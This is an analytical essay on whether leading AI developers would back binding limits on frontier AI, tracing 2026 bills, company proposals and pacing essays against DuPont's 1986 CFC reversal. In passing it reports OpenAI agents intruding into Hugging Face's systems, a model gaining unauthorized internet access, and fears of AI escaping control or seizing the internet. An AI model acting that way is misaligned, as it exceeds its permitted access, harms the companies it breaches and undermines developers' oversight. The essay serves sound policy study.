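Three federal proposals appeared within about a week in June 2026. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft, would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

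OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the day before that draft came out. It proposed a national framework built on what the state laws had in common, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision critique, found that the plan described the override of state law in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Under OpenAI's plan, an outside evaluator could not block a release.

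Anthropic went further. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on research and development. These companies would have to:

- test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
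- publish a risk report at least every six months;
- hire an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted reports;
- report critical incidents within 15 days.

Anthropic also wanted government to have some way to block dangerous models, but it listed several options without choosing among them. Under the strongest, an agency could ban further releases if a developer skipped its evaluations, or if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Under a weaker option, the agency would have to persuade a court. Anthropic accepted narrow federal preemption of state laws, but only if the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported this condition as the company's main message to Congress.

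In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times Anthropic's figure. The original version would have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

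### September 2026

Anthropic had meanwhile loosened a rule it had set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops new models, had committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally, so the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was more candid about this change than DuPont had been in handling its 1975 pledge, but its restraint now depended on what its rivals did.

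Pressure to slow down also came from inside the companies. Employees of AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask for a particular limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, interprets pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction can build AI above a specified capability. In July, OpenAI's AI agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion may have prompted what the companies' leaders then proposed, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

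OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned on:

- common tests and independent assessments;
- stronger cybersecurity;
- incident reporting;
- national preparedness for AI emergencies;
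- measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

The rules would cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described Lehane's post as a major push for binding rules. The post was a real change from OpenAI's warnings about a patchwork. Lehane also wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not endorse a federal bill by name, but he promised to work with Congress and support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

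At state level, OpenAI had already backed the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lehane grouped SB 315, a frontier safety law, with New York's and California's laws as a common set of safeguards for other states to copy. His *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called this route "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar laws and Congress later adopts them nationally. He now also backed four California bills that had passed the legislature, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

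Most of these bills place their main duties on someone other than AI developers. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet independence and transparency standards. AB 1864 would require companies that synthesize genes to screen their orders. Only SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots for children and teenagers, would directly regulate a product like OpenAI's, requiring age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls. SB 813 and AB 1405 matter because mandatory audits accomplish little without competent auditors, but neither would limit what a developer may build.

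Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

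The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but no court can enforce the agreement. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, published by the news outlet Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that by December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

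### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It was the first time a leading developer's proposals could be read as statutory text, and they were weaker than Anthropic's public statements had suggested.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government step in only against a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, meaning damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could halt a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, provided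 the fee did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed came close to the threshold.

The numbers came from SB 53, the California law, where they define the kind of catastrophe a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft made them the minimum for government intervention and added that the danger must be imminent. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency might have banned new releases merely because a developer had not completed its evaluations.

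Critics concentrated on the ban on action by other agencies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Anthropic's draft would apparently have required a judge's approval for such an intervention. That requirement could be a reasonable protection against arbitrary government action, but it would also protect Anthropic.

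The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out that this conflicts with the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...". The June framework allowed an override of roughly this scope, so the dispute is over whether the draft counted as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His comparison is fair. Anthropic had given Congress a text that others could criticize line by line, while its competitors had published outlines, but it had also given lawmakers a weaker alternative to an existing bill.

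Within days, Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the text did not include everything the company wanted and that it would leave states more room, for example in setting standards for evaluators. The blogger thezvi reprinted Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objected that a company's opening request tends to become the starting point for compromise.

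### After the midterm elections

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one (floor preemption). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

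On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account, describes them in detail:

1. Developers would assess risk whenever they began training a major model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
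3. Every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei now wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he opposed any exemption from civil liability. This was much stricter than the draft his company had circulated weeks earlier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

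Anthropic also acted on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. That wait was less than a quarter of the shortest one Anthropic wanted the law to require of everyone. Amodei described these measures as experiments that the company might change.

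Hours later Altman and Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. They also wanted common industry standards, so that companies that spent more time on safety would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorized internet access, and it said the pause had hurt it competitively.

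Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither statement committed a company to a particular rule. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, because large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs and small developers could not. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which would avoid much of that problem as long as Congress keeps the definition narrow.

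### Positions on particular rules

The table lists measures on which leading developers have taken a recorded position.

| Rule | What it binds | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits and liability for the largest models | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic in qualified support after amendments; Musk in favor |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary, but a route to compliance with the binding AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused |
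| SB 53, California (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI asked for harmonization in 2025 and for additions in 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Safety and incident-reporting duties similar to SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier safety duties on developers | OpenAI in favor |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | Designation of risk assessors; standards for AI auditors | OpenAI in favor |
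| FRONTIER Act, US House (2026) | Disclosure, audits and incident reports; government power to halt deployment | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own; OpenAI promised to support strong federal legislation without naming this bill in its September call |
| White House Accord (2026) | Nothing enforceable | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed |
| Amodei's five principles (2026) | Waiting periods; government power to block training, use or release | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive; not yet a bill |

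### A cap on their own main activity

By early December 2026, no leading AI developer had endorsed a named bill that would cap its main activity, which is training and releasing more capable models. Such a cap would limit how much computing power a company may use, how capable its models may become, or how fast it may improve them. The laws these developers supported require disclosure, reporting and audits.

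Amodei's November outline comes closest, because it would legally restrict Anthropic's own work and let a regulator stop a training run. However, he rejected limits on computing power and gave no values for the capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman's proposal is in principle a cap, but it also gives no numbers.

The waiting period, the only part with a figure attached, would slow the growth of capability without capping it. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 180 days, an illustrative figure, and must wait 90 days before each one can help build the next. At worst, the interval grows to 270 days and the pace falls by a third. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The freeze DuPont's scientists recommended in 1986, by contrast, would have held CFC production where it was.

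Amodei has gone further on enforcement than DuPont had at that stage. He has described an agency with the power to say no, while Glas's 1986 statement did not specify how rules would be enforced. But when Glas made his statement, governments were about to begin formal negotiations on the kind of treaty he endorsed, whereas no bill included Amodei's waiting period.

He has supported specific limits on other companies. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the same essay backed three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced American technology, including closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. Lawmakers were negotiating to attach them to a defense bill that had to pass before the end of the year. The bills would restrict Nvidia's sales and Chinese developers' access to computing power, but not Anthropic's own training.

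## Conditions under which a leading AI developer would back binding rules

In September 1986 DuPont asked governments to limit a product it sold. By December 2026 no leading AI developer had gone that far. The CFC record suggests six conditions that helped DuPont make its move:

1. It faced a credible threat of a harsher rule that would bind American companies and leave foreign rivals free.
2. It had something it could hope to sell at a profit under the rule.
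3. Governments could extend the rule to foreign rivals and enforce it.
4. The restricted product brought in a small part of its revenue.
5. Only a few companies made the product, and outsiders could count how much they made.
6. Its own scientists accepted the evidence of harm.

The list is a set of hypotheses because it rests on one company's history. DuPont had a small stake in CFCs and few competitors throughout its fight against regulation, so those two conditions can't explain why it changed its mind, though they made the change affordable and the treaty workable. The court's timetable and the scientists' review were new in 1986.

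Earlier comparisons between AI and the ozone treaties focus more on governments than on companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. Those differences are real, but these causes fit the treaty as amended in 1990 better than the version signed in 1987, when scientists still disagreed about the Antarctic ozone hole and most substitutes were not yet on the market. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body to develop advanced AI, also cites the Protocol as a precedent. But the Protocol left production with existing producers, and DuPont would hardly have supported a treaty that took its business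 away.

Other researchers have turned to arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty limiting the computing power that developers may use, borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The weapons treaties are better precedents for inspection but poorer guides to what a private company will accept, because it was governments that gave up the weapons.

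### A threat without a date

The harshest proposed American rule is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Lieu, who is carrying the bill, will join the leadership that sets the House Democrats' agenda in January.

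State governments are a second source of pressure. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They expect states may move faster than Congress. The executive branch can also act without a new law, as it did in June when it made Anthropic suspend two models.

Still, no court has set a deadline for a decision on AI rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor and that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto. A developer that waited could reasonably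 expect to get through 2027 without a strict federal law, while DuPont in 1986 could not expect the same for 1987.

The threat from state laws also differs from the one DuPont faced. DuPont feared a rule that bound it and left ICI alone, whereas a state can apply its law to any developer that does business there, including a foreign one. The industry's main complaint is therefore about cost and inconsistency. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a December panel for one standard across all 50 states and said conflicting rules would burden smaller businesses most. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would satisfy that complaint as well as a strong one would.

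State pressure therefore gives developers a reason to support a federal law only if that law replaces state laws. Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, so developers would gain much less by supporting it. If they back it anyway, the threat of state rules won't be the main reason.

### What could play the part of a substitute

DuPont could hope to replace CFCs with chemicals that did the same job. The rough equivalents for AI developers are safer models, the ability to pass audits, and narrower systems.

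*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to companies that build products on it. Those companies bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay higher fees for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to collect those fees. Competition among the buyers generally increases the investment. The analysis assumes that the buyers are alike, which is a strong assumption because companies as different as banks and game studios use AI models.

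AI developers have better prospects than DuPont did of selling safety, since DuPont's customers would not pay five to ten times as much for a refrigerant to protect the ozone layer. But AI buyers will pay only to avoid harms they would suffer themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its customers' data, but it has little reason to pay extra to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Developers can already sell the first kind of safety without a law. They would need a rule to create demand for the second, just as DuPont needed one to create demand for HFC-134a.

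Passing an audit doesn't change the model a customer gets, so it gives a developer an advantage only if some competitors fail. Anthropic's draft bill set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If every developer can find a lenient auditor, a company with excellent safety research gains no advantage from it.

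Narrow AI systems are the closest equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. A model built only for protein design or customer service could meet part of the demand without the general abilities that a rule restricts, much as HCFC-22 replaced CFCs in some air conditioners. But a leading developer's advantage lies in training very large general models, and many smaller companies can build narrow ones. DuPont expected its research skills to matter more after the switch, whereas a leading AI developer's skills would probably matter less. Some narrow systems are also dangerous, since one that only writes software could still speed up AI research.

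None of these prospects is as good as DuPont's, which was itself uncertain. Glas could say in 1986 that producers might have alternatives in about five years because chemists knew which compounds to test and what the tests involved. It is hard to see how anyone could similarly estimate when a developer will have a highly capable model that it can show to be safe.

### Foreign rivals

American developers worry mainly about Chinese developers, and the strongest lever over them is the supply of advanced chips. The United States has not used it consistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model involved. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas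 data centers. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply chips to China. Agents had investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

Lawmakers want tighter controls, and one bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would slow Chinese developers. Unlike a permanent ban, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions could be avoided by joining the treaty or meeting its limits. In the condition used earlier, a country joins when *pV* > *K*, where *V* is the trade it would otherwise lose. If China loses the chips whether or not it accepts a limit on training, *V* is zero and it has no commercial reason to accept one.

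Export controls can protect an American developer from being overtaken while it slows down, but they do not create a worldwide rule. DuPont wanted protection and a treaty, and the Montreal Protocol, which included trade restrictions, gave it both.

### A product that is nearly the whole business

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, so losing 85% of that business would have cut the company's total sales by 1.7%. Models are nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, so a rule that cost either company 10% of its model revenue would cause a loss almost six times as large relative to total sales. Investors have also paid for models that these companies have not built yet, which a limit on training threatens, whereas DuPont's investors were not counting on better CFCs.

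The largest difference between the two cases is how much the companies depend on the product being regulated. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they resemble DuPont, which earned only a small share of its revenue from CFCs, more closely than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google and Meta should therefore find it easier to accept limits on AI, but Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding rules in the greatest detail. One explanation is that the laws Anthropic and OpenAI have supported so far cost them very little. Another is that a company with only one product has more to lose if an AI disaster turns the public and governments against that product.

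DuPont's position in its market was also more secure than that of any leading AI developer. It was the largest CFC producer for decades, and customers and officials took its word on whether CFCs were replaceable. The research group Epoch AI counts 17 changes at the top of its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. No AI developer has held the lead long enough for its choices to determine what the others expect.

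Uncertainty about which company will lead could raise or lower support for a limit. A freeze would reward whichever company was ahead when it began, so the others would resist or ask for a later date. But a company that can't tell whether it will be first or third next year has less to lose from an equal limit than one with a safe lead.

### Whether rivals would rather slow down together

A disaster caused by one company's model could end the profits of every AI developer, which gives them all a reason to want limits. DuPont had no such reason, because ozone loss would not have closed it.

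Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which competition leads each company to spend too little on safety even though all would be better off if everyone spent more. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains, lose little if they alone cooperate, gain little if they alone defect, and all suffer if everyone defects. In 2019 the products were primitive and little money was at stake, and the gain from defecting alone is much larger now.

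*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's September essay, models the problem formally. Two companies each choose a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company's model is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* > *β*.

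Let *λ* be the disaster risk per unit of time that the companies face if they race, averaged in a suitable way. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at all times is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

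With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, making restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh studied when companies could slow down without government help, but their results also suggest when a company would want a law. Below the lower threshold, both companies earn more by racing, so both should oppose a limit even if the public badly needs one. Between the thresholds, both would earn more if both slowed down, but a company that slows down alone gives up the lead. A binding rule would make both slow down, so this is where a profit-seeking developer has the most reason to ask for a limit, even without a substitute or a regulatory rent.

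The model has only two companies, and both know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks *λ* is 0.3 will oppose a rule that a competitor who thinks it is 0.7 would welcome. The companies in the model also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider damage would slow down more readily.

### Counting training runs

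Only a handful of companies train models on the scale the FRONTIER Act covers, about as few as the major CFC producers. Their training runs are much harder to measure than CFC production was. DuPont had helped the industry set up a reliable system for reporting CFC production, and the Montreal Protocol needed little more than figures for tonnes made, traded and destroyed. A training run is a long calculation inside a private data center. An inspector would have to see the developer's records or track the chips, and would still not know whether the company had run part of the work somewhere else.

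The amount of computation used to train an AI model is a poor measure of its danger. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys about as much ozone whoever makes it, so the Montreal Protocol could weight each compound by the ozone it destroys and add up the totals. But the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year as methods improve. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Regulators would have to tighten a cap on computation often just to hold capability steady.

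Companies can also keep their best models secret. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cases where a rival learns of a new model only when its developer releases it, after a delay *L*. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating company can build before anyone responds. With the values above, and a constant disaster risk of 0.75 whenever models are ahead of safety research, the two companies can sustain a slowdown only if *L* is no more than about 0.27, or 14 weeks if the unit of time is a year. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows why Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators matters to any later limit: evaluators who work inside each company and can report what they find would shorten the delay.

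In the model, a slowdown survives any delay if the risk of disaster is high enough, because cheating is too dangerous for the cheater. That isn't safe to rely on, because a company that has decided to cheat has probably also decided that the risk is low.

Legislators have not fully addressed hidden models. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach because it began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

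### What the companies' own researchers accept

AI developers come closer to meeting this condition than DuPont did in 1986. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter on pacing the frontier, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and some signatories work for the leading companies. CNA reports that Amodei fears AI agents acting together could seize the whole internet in a year or less. Glas, by contrast, maintained that CFC emissions at their existing level posed no immediate danger.

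Steed and McFarland were able to recommend a freeze because they put a growth rate for CFC production into a standard atmospheric model and got an estimate of ozone loss, which any rival could check by doing the same. AI researchers have no accepted formula for turning an amount of computation, or a score on a capability test, into a probability of catastrophe, so they have no agreed way to calculate how much a given limit would help. A developer can therefore sincerely say that the danger is grave and still reject every specific limit as arbitrary.

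Governments have the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risk with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. It reports that where formal verification proves too difficult, researchers look to transparency, norms and communities of experts, which nuclear powers also relied on. The closest precedent from the ozone talks is probably the Würzburg meeting of April 1987, where scientists compared their ozone models for the negotiators. Having evaluators from several countries run the same tests on the same AI models would serve a similar purpose.

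### Audits, licenses and limits on training

A developer could meet these conditions for one kind of rule and fail them for another. The table gives a rough judgment for each.

| Condition | Audit duties | Licensing | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of a harsher domestic rule | Strong, from the states | Moderate, from shutdown bills | Weak |
| Something to sell under the rule | The same models | Approved models | Existing and narrower models |
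| Coverage of foreign rivals | Those that sell in the US | Those that sell in the US | None without a treaty |
| Small loss of revenue | Yes | Depends on the delay | No |
| Countable output | Not essential | Yes for releases, no for internal use | Poor |
| Evidence the company's scientists accept | Yes | Mostly | On the danger, but not on the threshold |

Audit requirements meet most of the conditions and, as expected, support for them is broad. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews. This support is closer to DuPont's work on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which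 the company backed while still fighting limits on Freon, than to its 1986 reversal.

Licensing is harder for a developer to back, because a government could refuse the license. OpenAI has come close to asking for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company's September proposal included evaluation gates before deployment. How much such a gate would hurt a developer depends on how long it takes to pass and who sets the pass mark. At the recent rate of turnover, a 60-day approval process would last longer than the average company stays at the top of Epoch's index. If every competitor waited equally long, the order of release would not change and the loss would be modest. But a foreign developer that did not have to wait could take customers outside the United States.

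Developers and many of their critics disagree about who should set the standard. ARI (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 that government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory safety standards. A developer that writes its own standard and hires its own evaluator has accepted an audit duty but not a license, because a license requires that someone else can fail the developer.

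Limits on training meet the fewest conditions. They directly restrict what the companies plan to sell next, they fail if foreign rivals ignore them, and inspectors can't easily measure compliance. If a limit kept the leader from improving its models, the others would catch up, and customers would choose among similar products on price, as they did with CFCs. But every company would save the money it now spends on larger training runs. A developer that supported a limit would probably do so to avoid a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would also need to trust that its rivals were complying.

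### The entrenchment objection

Many critics think that AI companies ask for regulation to protect themselves from competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies George Stigler's theory of regulation to technology companies, arguing that those who call for rules often help to write them and so "convert public fears into private moats". *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raised the same concern after the heads of Google and OpenAI asked for more regulation. Rules are more expensive for small companies and new entrants to follow, so the request helps the leaders whatever their intent.

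Regulatory capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, so critics do not need to prove bad faith. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that regulators depend on companies for expertise, staff move between the two, and companies decide which problems get attention. Captured regulation can be worse than no regulation. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that it may act as a smokescreen that discourages governments from acting when they most need to.

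The prospect of hurting competitors is a weak explanation for DuPont's 1986 reversal, though it is often cited. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the policy scholar Adil Najam says that the American and European market leaders felt growing competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China, and realized that limits would hurt those competitors more. That may describe the 1990s, but in 1986 the European leaders had the same expertise as DuPont and still resisted limits. The treaty also gave many developing countries ten more years to comply.

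Supporters of the AI proposals reply that the financial thresholds in Anthropic's June framework and the Kill Switch Act would exempt small companies. This answers the complaint about start-ups, but it is less convincing for a company that has grown just large enough to challenge the leaders, the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% from one with $50 billion. Neither figure would decide who survives in this market, where the cost of computing matters far more, but a strict licensing system could be much more expensive.

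The companies' lobbying looks more like an attempt to keep their own duties light than an attempt to shut out rivals, which would involve asking for demanding rules that only they could meet. Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. According to Hashim, the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm to the public of not blocking the model. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could have made the rules stronger. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others had earlier pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build on general-purpose models instead of those that make them. The danger is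 that such lobbying produces a weak law that blocks a stronger one.

Some researchers would reduce the risk of capture by having governments license several private regulators that compete for clients. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) concedes that this is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Having so few developers would make a treaty easier to police, but private regulators would have too few clients to choose from and a strong incentive to please them.

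### Why the motive does not settle the matter

A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme through the ozone negotiations, called the Montreal Protocol the start of "a new era of environmental statesmanship". In 1990 he also said that the chemical industry had supported it for commercial reasons, according to *Du Pont*. The two views are compatible because the Protocol's effect on the ozone layer does not depend on DuPont's motives.

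The simple model of a production cap separates the question of whether producers profit from a rule from the question of whether society benefits. Suppose the cap halves sales, and let *M* be the original sales multiplied by the difference between the most any customer would have paid for a unit and what the unit cost. Producers gain *M*/4 from the higher price. Customers lose that amount, plus another *M*/8 because some of them no longer buy. The *M*/4 is a transfer from customers to producers, so only the *M*/8 is a loss to society. If the rule prevents more than *M*/8 of harm to the public, society gains overall, even though the producers make money they did nothing to earn.

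A critic of an AI rule therefore has to show that it would do little for safety, that it would cost more than it saves, or that a better rule was available. Evidence that a developer would profit from the rule proves none of these, but it is a good reason to look more closely, and it helps predict what the company will do next. Anyone who understood DuPont's interest in substitutes in 1988 could have foreseen that it would defend HCFCs two years later. Knowing a developer's interests also helps a reader decide which clauses to read first, namely those that determine who chooses the evaluators, which state laws are overridden, and who can change the thresholds.

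A company's motives matter more when it is also regulators' main source of information. Officials relied on DuPont to say how soon CFC substitutes would be ready, and they depend even more on AI developers to say what unreleased models can do. A company with a stake in the answer may give a biased one, so rules that depend on such information need a way to check it.

### Signs of a similar move

The first sign that an AI developer would back binding rules would probably be public support for a named bill or treaty that could stop its next training run, even while it argued about the terms. A specific proposed limit would probably come later. In 1986, DuPont stopped treating uncertainty as a reason to wait and endorsed a limit on its own product in negotiations that were about to begin. Glas's statement for the company gave no ceiling, base year or date, and anyone waiting for one would have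 missed the reversal until governments were already negotiating over the details.

Some evidence that a developer will back binding rules might appear before it announces its support. DuPont's scientists began their review three months before the company announced its new position, and they used a standard model that outsiders could run. A developer could publish a similar analysis, with its own forecast of how fast its AI models will improve and when its safeguards would no longer be adequate.

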